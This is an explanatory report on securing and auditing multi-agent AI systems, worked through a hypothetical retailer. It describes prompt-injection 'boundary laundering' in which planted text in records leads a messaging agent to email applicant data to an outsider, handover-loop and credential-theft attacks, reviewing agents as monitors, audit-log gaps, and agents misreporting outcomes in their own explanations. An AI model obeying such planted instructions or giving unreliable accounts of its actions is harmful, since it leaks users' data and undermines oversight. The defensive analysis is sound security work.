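ServiceNow and Copilot Studio connect agents inside one company's platform. Agents from different companies can find each other through A2A. Each agent publishes a file called an agent card at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name, address, skills and sign-in requirements.

Otsuka and colleagues note that the cards are self-declared. A publisher can sign a card, which shows that nobody has altered it since and links it to the publisher's key. But no third party checks whether the card's statements are true, so a fraudster can publish a card for a "parcel claims agent" with a valid signature.

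The card's description may also affect which agent gets the work, because orchestrators choose partly by description. A useful safeguard in Copilot Studio's own connections is that the maker of the calling agent controls the connected agent's description, and later changes by the connected agent's owner don't carry over automatically.

The retailer should therefore use a card to learn how to contact an agent, and use its own register to decide whether to trust the agent. If the retailer works with a delivery company, it can get that company's key through the people who signed the contract, and record which tasks the delivery agent may request. A new skill on the card should not give the agent new permissions.

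### Hostile text that becomes a trusted instruction

A trusted colleague's agent can also pass on text written by a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that each had a strong defence against prompt injection.

The defence, CaMeL, divides an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's instruction and writes a fixed program of steps. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but can't call any tools. Text planted in that material can change the quarantined model's output, but it can't add a step to the program.

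Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, an orchestrator summarised them, and a messaging agent sent the result. The researchers had planted an instruction among the records. It did not change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as its user's instruction. The messaging agent then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

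Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change what the system does. The proof assumes only that users can make ordinary requests, such as asking one agent to use another's result in its next instruction.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message one agent sends another into an instruction and data values. The instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. Software outside the models enforces both rules. At the retailer, the support agent would send a fixed instruction to process a refund, with the order number, amount and customer's words as data.

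The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with these average results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Securing each agent separately stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and every attack that still succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the researchers adapted the attacks from a benchmark for single agents, and attacks aimed at the handover might succeed much more often. The averages also hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, the success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5.

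The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Securing each agent therefore caused most of the loss, and protecting the handovers as well added fairly little.

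Shared memory can hide where text came from in the same way, after a delay. If the support agent saves a hostile sentence from a ticket in its notes, the finance agent may read it a week later as the company's own record. The AgentCore starter roles, which let any agent alter any other's memories, would make this easier. The retailer can store the source of every note and keep customers' words in a separate field. If the finance agent needs only the order number and the amount, the retailer can also block it from reading case notes.

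### One mistake passed down the chain

An error can spread between agents without any attacker. Suppose a customer writes that one mug in a set of four has broken, and the support agent summarises this as four broken mugs. The finance agent refunds four, a stock agent writes off four, and a purchasing agent claims compensation for four from the supplier. The later records all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

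Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the "zone of indifference" in human organisations, the range of orders people carry out without thinking. An agent will generally comply with a request unless it breaks a definite rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of agents unchallenged. In the mug example, each agent should receive a link to the original ticket along with the summary, and the finance agent should check the quantity in the ticket before it pays.

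Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, made the most direct comparison of the security of single agents and teams of agents. They kept the user's task, the tools, the model and the browser the same, and changed only whether one agent or a team of specialists did the work. They exposed both setups to hostile web pages.

One attack made two agents in the team hand a task back and forth until the software crashed. It succeeded 80% of the time on average across three of the four models tested. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted the attack and detected it in 92% of runs. The attack can't work on a single agent, which has no other agent to hand the task to. The crash depended on how one framework, CrewAI, handles unfinished calls, so another platform might respond differently. Limiting the number of handovers should stop the loop on any platform.

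The other two attacks, which aimed to steal passwords and session tokens, could work against either a single agent or a team. For each attack, the team was much more vulnerable than the single agent under at least one combination of model and settings, but Malla and Siby conclude that resistance depended mostly on the model. In the session-token scenario, an agent saved a file of login data and handed control back. When another agent later asked it to upload the file, it no longer had the context showing that the contents were sensitive.

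*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers more kinds of attack, with 14 routes into a six-agent system. Four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. These figures measure how much the defences help, not how a six-agent system compares with a single agent.

The evidence doesn't support merging the retailer's agents. A single agent would avoid handovers, but it would read tickets from strangers and also be able to send them money. Splitting the work is safer if the finance agent checks the requests it receives, but may be no safer if it pays whatever the support agent requests.

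### Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain

In August 2026, Muruaga, an independent researcher, proposed the Agentic Principal Chain to enforce narrowing automatically. A gateway outside the model holds a signed record of what each person and agent in a session may do, and checks every tool call against it.

Each scope S has four parts: the resources R that a principal may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform. At a handover, the gateway combines the two scopes:

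S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permissions intersect, so they can only shrink. The prohibitions add up, so they can only grow.

The record also contains budgets, including one for blast radius. Every resource gets a score between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse could do. An agent can reach a resource only if it is in the agent's scope and its score fits within the remaining budget. Muruaga proves that this reachable set never grows at a handover:

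1. The receiving agent's resources are a subset of the sender's, because the scopes intersect.
2. Its budget ceiling is no higher than the sender's.
3. It inherits everything the sender has already spent, so it has no more budget left than the sender.
4. Anything it can reach, the sender could therefore reach too, and the same argument applies to every later handover.

For example, Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.72 for a customer record. Suppose the support agent has a ceiling of 0.90 and has spent 0.40, which leaves 0.50, enough for either the calendar entry or the document. Muruaga's default cuts the ceiling by 30% at each handover, so the finance agent's ceiling is 0.63. The finance agent also inherits the 0.40 already spent, which leaves 0.23, enough only for the calendar entry. This contains an attacker well, but a finance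 agent may need the customer record to do its job, so the retailer would have to adjust the numbers.

The proof shows only that the blast radius won't grow, so it can stay as large as it was if the retailer gives both agents the same broad scope and the same ceiling. The system also checks the type of action but not the details of each call. It can control whether the finance agent may issue refunds at all, but the payment system would still have to enforce the €200 limit.

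The combination rules target harm that takes several steps, each permitted on its own, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The gateway records the types of action taken in the session, including those of earlier agents in the chain, and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited pair. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it elsewhere and then sending the copy. No sequence of allowed actions can cause a harmful outcome if every such outcome requires at least one prohibited combination.

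This rule would immediately cause problems for the retailer, because its support agent constantly reads customers' records and emails customers, who are outsiders. Muruaga allows a session's declared purpose to lift the ban on a particular pair of actions, but lifting it here would remove the protection from the agent that reads strangers' tickets. A better solution might be a separate email tool that can write only to the address on the order, so that the rules could treat those emails as a different type of action.

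Muruaga's evaluation has 3,154 instances:

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains with two to eight handovers | 99 | All came out as expected |
| InjecAgent, a set of prepared attacks | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Disruptive attacks fell from 100% to 0%, stealthy ones from 100% to 30% |
| AgentDojo, with the attacker's tool call inserted | 609 | 18 attacks succeeded (3.0%) |
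| AgentDojo, completion of the user's task | 949 | Completion fell by 13.9 points, or 8.6 with simulated human approval |
| Muruaga's own attacks on the system | 43 | The gateway blocked 23 of 24 attack variants and admitted the 19 legitimate ones |

Inserting the attacker's tool call directly is a good test because the result doesn't depend on whether an attacker can trick a particular model. Attempts to send data out failed in all four AgentDojo settings. The 60.4% for direct harm is expected, since a single permitted action doesn't break any combination rule.

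Utility fell more on some tasks than on others. On the banking tasks, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strict settings, so a finance department would be affected more than most. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, as 99% of checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond, not counting network delays.

The evaluation provides less evidence about handovers than its size suggests, because most instances test a single agent's tool calls. The main evidence on handovers is the 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote. On AgentDojo, Progent, an existing system that controls a single agent's permissions, also reduced successful attacks to zero in the settings where Muruaga compared the two systems, and it completed tasks at about the same rate.

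The guarantees also rest on demanding assumptions. They hold only if the attacker can't compromise the gateway or forge its signatures, the gateway checks the actions of parallel agents one at a time, and the list of prohibited combinations is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The gateway also keeps no record of past actions after a session ends, so it doesn't stop an attacker who reads data in one session and sends it in another. A hostile note in shared memory could help an attacker do this. Muruaga acknowledges these limits, and adds that the proofs are not machine-checked and that all the benchmarks are synthetic.

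The retailer can use the central idea without adopting the whole system. It can calculate the intersection in ordinary software at the one handover that moves money, and write two or three combination rules for its most sensitive data.

### Whether a second agent can replace a human reviewer

Staff can't approve every handover, so a company may want another agent to do it. A reviewing agent doesn't get tired and could read all 600 of the retailer's daily tickets.

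A reviewing agent adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose the finance agent and the reviewing agent each accept 10 of every 100 fraudulent refund requests. If their errors are unrelated, only one request in 100 gets past both. If they accept the same fraudulent requests, all 10 still get through. This overlap is more likely when both agents run on the same model and read the same summary.

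Neither Malla and Siby nor Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an agent whose sole job was to review others, so their studies offer only indirect evidence here. The closest thing to a gatekeeper in Malla and Siby's team of agents was the credential manager, the only agent with access to saved passwords. When the password attack succeeded, this agent supplied a real password to a fake login page because another agent had asked for it, without checking the page's address. Three of the four models never detected the handover loop under their normal instructions. With added safety instructions, one of the three detected it 33% of the time. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that a well-chosen model could do far better.

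A reviewing agent that reads free text is also vulnerable to boundary laundering. The retailer could protect it by showing it only the order number, price, amount and payee, taken directly from the order system, but ordinary code can compare those four values more reliably. A model is worth using for judgments such as whether a customer's account of the damage is believable, which require it to read what the customer wrote.

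Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider automated checks suitable for results that are easy to verify, but want a person involved or an immediate stop when a critical, irreversible action goes wrong. In a long chain, they suggest that each agent check the next one and send a signed report back up. That works only if the agent at the top has good reason to trust the checking, perhaps because an outside body has certified it. As with an agent card, the signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is correct.

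The retailer shouldn't let a second agent replace the manager for large refunds, but it could let one hold suspicious refunds for the manager to review. If the second agent can stop a payment but can't approve one above the clerk's limit, an attacker who fools it gains very little. The main risk is that the manager checks less carefully because an agent has already looked.

The retailer can also measure what the reviewing agent contributes. It could send 100 invented bad refunds through a test copy of the system, using different models for the two agents, and count how many each agent misses and how many both miss. If both miss many of the same refunds, the reviewing agent needs a different model or different information.

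The manager also needs more information to decide on a refund that the reviewing agent has held. She has to know who first asked for it and what each agent did with the request, but the message the finance agent received shows only that the support agent sent it.

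## Testing whether the logs can explain an action

The manager has to check the logs to learn who first asked for the refund. The logs are useful only if they form an audit trail, a set of records from which a third party can reconstruct who did what, when and under whose authority. The developer who built the support agent can often guess what happened from a few lines of output, but an auditor who has never seen the agent can't.

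### The fields a record needs

Suppose the support agent emailed the customer with the cracked kettle at 14:07 on a Tuesday to tell her that her refund was on its way. A complete record of that email has eight fields:

| Field | Entry for this email | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer 4821, signed in | Who asked |
| Agent and version | Support agent, version 14 | Which instructions and tools applied |
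| Delegation chain | Customer to support agent | Whether another agent passed the work on |
| Triggering input | The ticket and its text | Whether planted text played a part |
| Tool call and parameters | Send email, with recipient and text | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because the address matches the order | Why the platform let it through |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message, with its ID | Whether the email went out |
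| Time | 14:07:32 | What came before and after |

The version of the agent's instructions is easy to overlook. If the head of support rewrites the instructions on Wednesday, reading them on Thursday won't explain an email the agent sent on Tuesday. Running the agent again may not help either, because a model can give different outputs for the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

The refund has a longer delegation chain than this email because it also passes through the finance agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls each handover in such a chain "a potential accountability gap", since agents pass on work and credentials without anyone explicitly assigning responsibility.

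### Activity logs, model traces and audit records

An activity log records which account did what to which object, and when. For example, the mail server's list of sent messages is good evidence that the email went out, because it comes from the system that sent it, but it probably contains nothing about the ticket.

A model trace records the steps within one run of an agent. Google Cloud's *Manage observability settings* defines a trace as a collection of spans, each a single timed piece of work, such as a database query. Developers mostly use traces to find faults. In an Agentforce example from Scott's *Agent Platform Tracing* (2026), an action failed although the workflow it called had run without an error. One step's name suggested that it created an account record, but the details in its span showed that it was a search that had found nothing. A trace like this can show how a step went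 wrong without showing who authorised it.

A tamper-resistant audit record is one that neither the agent nor its administrators can change without detection. One common technique is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text is altered. Each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. The company can detect the edit as long as it keeps a recent hash somewhere the editor can't reach.

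The chain protects entries only after the system has written them. It doesn't show that an entry was correct, or that the system wrote an entry for every action.

Some platform logs may be easier to change. ServiceNow's *Generative AI Controller tables* describes a generative AI log with fields for who last updated an entry and how many updates it has had. These updates may be routine, such as a new status when a task finishes, but the reviewer should find out who can make them.

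### Following one email in both directions

The test starts from something the agent has already done:

1. Pick a completed action from the system where it took effect.
2. Find the tool call that caused it, and the agent and version that made the call.
3. Find the input that started the run, and the person behind that input.
4. Find the authorization, meaning the rule that allowed the action and the person who approved that rule.
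5. Trace forward from the run to every message, changed record and further agent.

To trace Tuesday's email, the reviewer takes the message ID from the mail server and looks it up in the gateway's log. The matching entry shows that version 14 of the support agent called the email tool, using a token that names customer 4821. The reviewer then uses the session number to find her ticket.

That identifies who asked, but a customer can't authorise the retailer's software to send email. The policy entry shows that the gateway allowed the call under a rule that limits emails to the address on the order. According to the register, the head of support approved both the rule and the agent's use of the email tool. The backward trace therefore ends at two people, the customer and the head of support.

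Tracing forward from the email, the reviewer finds that the mail server recorded a successful delivery to one recipient. The support agent also sent the finance agent a refund request, and the payment system shows that the customer got $30 two minutes later. Without that payment, the email's promise would have been false, and the reviewer could not have discovered this from the email's own record.

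The platform also saved a copy of the email to the customer's record. Since a changed record can trigger another agent, the reviewer checks what else ran at 14:07 and finds that a marketing agent removed the customer from a mailing list. Nobody intended this, and it isn't on the delegation map. The forward trace ends when the only remaining effects are outside the company, such as the customer forwarding the email to a friend.

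Someone who didn't build the agent should trace the action using only the records. If they have to ask the developer what a field means, the company needs to document it. The action fails the test if they can't tell what happened without asking.

### What 60 emails can establish

One successful trace shows only that the retailer can explain that email. To learn about the rest, the reviewer can trace a random sample of 60. If a fraction p of all emails is untraceable, the chance that all 60 turn out traceable is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

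p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If all 60 sampled actions are traceable, the 95% upper bound on the untraceable share is about 5%. If the true share were higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would be fully traceable.

Even with 60 out of 60 emails traced, 30 a day could be untraceable if the retailer's agent sends 600 a day. Lowering the bound on the untraceable share to 1% takes about 300 traceable emails in a row. If one of the 60 can't be traced, the bound rises to nearly 8%, and the reviewer should find out why before sampling more.

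The sample of emails has to come from the mail server. A sample from the agent's own log would leave out any email the log missed, so the test could find no gaps even if half the emails were missing. The sample should also cover the whole period the company might need to explain, because testing only last week's emails wouldn't show that older records expired in the spring. Refunds need a separate test, and with only 12 large ones a day, the reviewer could trace every large refund from one day.

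A bound on ordinary emails also doesn't apply to someone who deliberately chooses actions the logs miss. If one unusual kind of request leaves no record, a random sample may hardly ever include it, but a dishonest employee who knows about it can use it every time.

### The 2025 Copilot audit log flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had such a gap. When Copilot summarises a file for someone, the audit log should show that it opened the file on that person's behalf. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that if Copilot's answer didn't link to the file, the log didn't show the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he came across this while testing a product that relied on the log.

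An employee could therefore have read sensitive files through Copilot before leaving for a competitor, without leaving a record of which ones. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for August 17, 2025, with no action needed from customers. It didn't issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

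Korman later learned that Zenity's Michael Bargury had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Companies that used Copilot during that time may have incomplete logs, and nothing in Pistachio's account suggests that the fix restored the missing entries. Korman's statement that a customer's log is "probably wrong" goes further than his evidence, since he didn't measure how often the gap occurred. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes no specific harm, but such harm would be hard to find without complete logs.

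Microsoft told customers nothing about the flaw, even though a company that used its 2025 logs in a dismissal or a data breach investigation would want to know that they might have gaps. Microsoft could reasonably say that a CVE number is for flaws customers have to fix themselves, but that doesn't explain why it didn't notify them.

### Changes to agents that went unrecorded

A second fault affected the records of changes to agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log when someone changed an agent's sign-in settings, changed its conversation logging, shared it, or published it, although Microsoft's documentation listed all four actions as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and stopped recording its conversations, and the security team would have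 had no record of either change. Anonymous conversations also don't produce the usual Copilot log entry, because that entry requires a signed-in user.

Microsoft fixed all four by October 5, 2025. When Datadog tested again in November, the entries for sign-in settings and conversation logging were missing or appeared only sometimes. Microsoft planned another fix for January, but in March 2026 its engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog still could, so customers shouldn't assume the two entries are reliable.

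The retailer can check this itself by making each change on a test agent, waiting 24 hours as Datadog did, and looking for the log entry. Since Datadog saw entries disappear again after a successful fix, the retailer should repeat the check every few months.

In 2024, the security company Sysdig noticed a change in how Amazon logged errors from some calls to Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to Sysdig's *Bedrock Slip*, Amazon eventually explained that the logging behaviour was intended but not yet documented. An alert that relied on the old format could have stopped working without anyone noticing.

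### What the platforms record by default

A log can also work exactly as documented and still lack what the reviewer needs. The vendors' current documentation gives these defaults:

| Platform | Default | What the customer has to turn on or set up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot and Copilot Studio | User and administrator activity, once the organisation has auditing on | Activity in non-Microsoft AI applications |
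| Amazon AgentCore Gateway | Changes to the gateway itself | Tool calls |
| Google Agent Platform | Administrative changes | Reads, session events and code that agents run |
| Salesforce Agentforce | No back-end traces | Back-end traces, and audit data on model use |
| ServiceNow | Generative AI log entries, kept for 180 days | Tracking beyond six months |

Microsoft's default logging is the most useful of these for tracing an agent's actions. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the agent and its version, the files the agent opened, whether each access succeeded, and whether a file contained a suspected prompt injection. The policy field is for access that a policy blocked or restricted, so a permitted action may have no recorded reason. None of the common fields records the chain of agents.

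On AgentCore, the retailer could show who set up the gateway to the email tool but not that the agent had used it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that customers must enable the log of tool calls and pay extra for it. AWS logs calls to Bedrock models by default, according to *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, so the reviewer might see that a model ran at 14:07 but not what the agent did next.

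Google's default logs are similarly limited. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, creating or deleting an agent's memory counts as an administrative change, which Google logs by default and customers can't turn off. Retrieving a memory or running code in a sandbox counts as data access, which Google logs only after the customer enables it. If a hostile note in shared memory misled the finance agent, the default log could show when someone created the note but not when the agent read it.

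Salesforce's back-end traces start only when an administrator switches them on, and Scott says they don't cover earlier events. Salesforce's *Close the Agentforce Usage Visibility Gap With the AI Usage Data Model* gives the same warning about audit data. A company that turns these on after an incident can't use them to investigate it.

### Where the trail breaks

Even with every log switched on, the trace can fail at several points. A shared service account breaks it almost immediately.

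Logs may also omit the content of an action. The sample record in AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* shows which tool an agent called, but replaces the parameters and the result with "REDACTED". At the retailer, a record like this would show that the agent sent an email but not to whom. Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant and agent product, logs prompts and responses only if the customer turns on a separate setting. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* adds that the model field is empty if a specialised agent does all the work on a request.

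Some information is logged in unexpected places. In the AWS sample, the standard identity field of a successful call contains "anonymous", and the user's identifier is much further down, among the claims copied from the token. Errors are also recorded outside the usual error fields, so searching those fields for refused requests would miss them. AWS advises against using an email address as the identifier, which is sensible for privacy but means the retailer must keep a separate list matching identifiers to customers for at least as long as it keeps the logs.

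Records are also often scattered. Microsoft's audit entry identifies each message by number, and compliance staff read the text in another tool. For ServiceNow, a reply in the customer forum thread *Now Assist* directs an administrator to four tables, one of which has the chat history for agents. The company's own page, *Agent traceability and monitoring* (2026), mainly points to guardrail logs and usage dashboards, which are useful for spotting trends but less useful for explaining one email. Salesforce handles this better because its conversation record and back-end trace share an ID, so a reviewer can match what the customer wrote to the steps that followed.

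A trace can go back only as far as the retained logs. AWS keeps its default event history for 90 days. According to ServiceNow's *Generative AI Controller release notes* (2025), ServiceNow kept its generative AI log for 30 days until an update to its Zurich release raised this to 180. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* lists a retention period of up to 180 days for administrative changes to Copilot agents, or 365 with a more expensive licence. If a customer disputes a refund after seven months, the payment will still be in the accounts, but the record of why it was made may be gone. The retailer can avoid this by copying the logs to its own storage.

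A broken link between a tool call and its authorization is the hardest to repair. One log may show that the support agent sent an email at 14:07, while another system's log shows that a policy check succeeded at about the same time. If the agent handled three tickets around then, nobody can tell which check belongs to which email. The gateway should give each policy check an ID and write that ID into the record of the tool call.

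MCP doesn't yet require anything like this. Its 2026 roadmap lists audit trails as a gap for companies, but Dumbris (2026) reports in *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* that the protocol's maintainers are leaving the work to extensions and a new working group. The retailer's order server and email server could therefore both follow the standard and keep incompatible logs, or none. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, reports that a newer roadmap from August makes agent identity one of five priorities.

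The specification scheduled for July 28, 2026 includes trace context, an identifier that travels with a request from one system to the next. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry body, calls it "an audit spine". It should make records from different systems much easier to join, but it shows only that they belong to the same request. The reviewer still needs a record of who permitted that request.

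### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The support agent's explanation of why it sent the email can't replace a log. Asking the agent would be much quicker, and its answer will probably be fluent and may well be right, but the model writes that answer after the event and may have no stored record of its reasons. If planted text in the ticket led the agent to send the email, the same text may still be in its input when it explains itself, and could influence the explanation too.

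The model also lacks much of the relevant information. The connector chose the credential, the gateway applied the rule, and the mail server delivered the message, but the model received only what those systems returned to it. If the email tool returned "success" and the message then bounced, the agent would report, based on that result, that the customer had received it.

Automatic records can have the same problem. In the Copilot flaw, whether a file appeared in the log depended on how the assistant worded its reply. Traces produced by the agent's own code can be unreliable too, because anyone who can change the code can change what they record. A compromised agent that can write logs, as Google's agent identities can by default, may be able to add false entries.

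The most reliable records come from systems that the agent can't control, such as the gateway or the payment system, and are stored where the agent's account can't change them. The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If it mentions a sentence in the ticket, the reviewer can read that sentence.

Scott suggests letting staff ask about traces in plain language through Slackbot, an assistant in the chat program Slack. In his example, a user asks why a request took four seconds, and Slackbot uses the trace's spans to answer that it took 2.69 seconds. This is a good way to find a fault because the answer comes from recorded data. For an audit, the reviewer should still run the query directly and keep the result, because Slackbot's summary is also written by a model.

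### How much to log

Full logs can also expose sensitive data. At 600 tickets a day, 180 days of complete records would contain 108,000 conversations, many with names and home addresses. Someone without access to the customer database might be able to read much of it in the log. Tool parameters can also include passwords or keys, and an intruder who finds them in the log can use them to access other systems.

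Vendors leave content out of logs to protect personal data. Google warns that logging prompts and responses captures such data, and the documentation for its agent development kit says that deploying an agent with tracing turns content capture off by default. That default is reasonable for a developer's traces, but when an agent sends email or pays refunds, a record without the recipient or the amount isn't enough to explain the action.

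The retailer can log the eight fields for every action but store the text of tickets and emails separately, with fewer readers and a shorter retention period. The main record would contain a hash of the text, so a reviewer could later confirm that the stored copy is the original. Software should remove passwords and keys before saving anything. Google's access controls already support part of this, because the ordinary log-reading role doesn't let users read data access logs in the default storage. ServiceNow similarly restricts personnel-related entries in its generative AI log to personnel administrators.

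Cost is a weaker objection to detailed logging than it used to be. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* announced that session tracing and the standard dashboards no longer use up customers' credits. AWS still charges for recording tool calls, and its *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* advises customers to be careful how long they leave it on, but incidents can happen while logging is off. With five steps per ticket, the retailer would produce 3,000 short records a day, or about 1.1 million a year, which is modest for a business system. Storing the full text of every model call would take far more space.

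### Which logging duties apply now

Some legal duties already apply, though most are not specific to AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer must protect customers' data, be able to demonstrate that it complies, and generally report a serious breach within 72 hours of learning of it. The GDPR doesn't require the eight fields, but the breach report has to describe what happened and roughly how many people it affected, and the retailer can't do that if its logs don't show whose records the agent read. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data, so the retailer can't use it to justify storing every conversation indefinitely.

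Some industries have more explicit rules. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule requires health-care organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, which is why Korman thought hospitals should have heard about the Copilot flaw. Banks and insurers in the EU have had logging duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. Companies that handle card payments usually have to follow the card industry's security standard, by contract rather than by law. It requires 12 months of logs for the systems it covers, so a 90-day or 180-day default is too short for an agent in one of those systems.

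The EU has postponed its AI-specific logging rules. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, the date Kurtz and Krawiecka still gave in April. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

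The retailer's support agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would be. If the retailer plans to use one, it should set the retention period now rather than rely on a platform's 180-day default, because six calendar months are always at least 181 days.

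## Judging how common the gaps are and what harm they have done

Several surveys from 2026 estimate what percentage of companies have these gaps, but most were published or paid for by companies that sell security products. The surveys relied on what someone at each surveyed company said about its agents, and nobody inspected the systems.

### Who asked whom

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published a survey with Token Security, which sells identity security for agents and other software. 68% of organisations claimed high visibility into their agents and automated workflows, and 82% had discovered at least one in the past year that security or IT didn't know about. If every organisation answered both questions, at least 50% claimed high visibility and had also discovered an unknown agent or workflow (68 + 82 − 100 = 50).

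The Alliance calls this misplaced confidence, which may be right for many of the companies. But a company that searches hard for agents will also find more that it didn't know about, and may then have good reason to feel confident. The 18% that found nothing may not have looked. The Alliance's summary omits the number of respondents and the exact questions, so a reviewer should get both from the full report before quoting the figures.

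Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* describes its method more fully. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives in six countries, and finalised the data in June. Respondents rated how far they agreed with three short statements: that they knew where their agents were, what they could connect to and what they could do. Between 45% and 47% agreed with each, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly.

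Okta's summary describes these answers in more specific terms than the statements used. It presents agreement with the third statement as confidence in authorizing individual tool calls "using context and intent clues". If the published statements are the full wording, the people who agreed with them were not claiming anything that precise.

The country results are also less reliable than they look. A third of the respondents were in the UK, and 14.1%, about 43 people, were in the US. In a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for all 306 respondents and about 15 for those in the US. Okta reports that just 12% of US security chiefs feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk, but that is about five of the respondents.

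Gravitee's survey, also from 2026, often reaches readers secondhand. AGAT Software's *AI Agent Security in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, credits Gravitee with the finding that only 24.4% of organisations have full visibility into which agents communicate with one another. The post also says that 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys for authentication between agents. Otsuka and colleagues make a broader claim with the same percentage, giving it as the share of organisations that run agents on shared keys in general.

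Illumio's sample of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers is the largest of those clearly described. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported the results for Help Net Security on October 22, and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the respondents came from 10 markets. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other.

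### What 84% and 49% have in common

In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Suppose both questions went to the same people. Even if everyone who could audit every action also claimed visibility, they would account for only 49 of the 84 percentage points:

84% − 49% = 35%

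At least 35% of the 1,100 respondents, or 385, therefore claimed visibility without full auditability. The share is at most 51%, because only 51% lacked full auditability. If Illumio had instead asked the second question only of those who answered yes to the first, the 49% would be a share of the 84%. About 41% of all respondents would then have full auditability, and 43% would have visibility without it.

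The two answers can both be true, because a company can know that its support agent reads the order database without having a record of each order it read. "Every action" is also a demanding standard, since an honest respondent who knew of one gap would have to say no.

The 49% may be the less believable figure. Several major platforms leave the necessary logging off by default, and some respondents who said they could audit everything have probably never tried to trace an action from start to finish.

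Visibility figures from different surveys are even harder to compare. According to *Rubrik survey warns of AI agents outpacing security* (Lagonsin, 2026), the data backup company Rubrik found 23% among more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, less than a third of Illumio's 84%. Rubrik published its results in April and Illumio in October, but the difference isn't evidence that visibility rose in those six months, because the companies asked different people different questions.

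### How many companies share credentials between agents

Surveys of a more concrete practice disagree too. Three of them asked in some form about shared credentials:

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Relying on shared keys between agents | 45.6% |
| Okta | Governing agents' access with shared credentials or broad service accounts | 21% |
| Survey reported by SecureWorld | Agents sharing or inheriting credentials | 3% |

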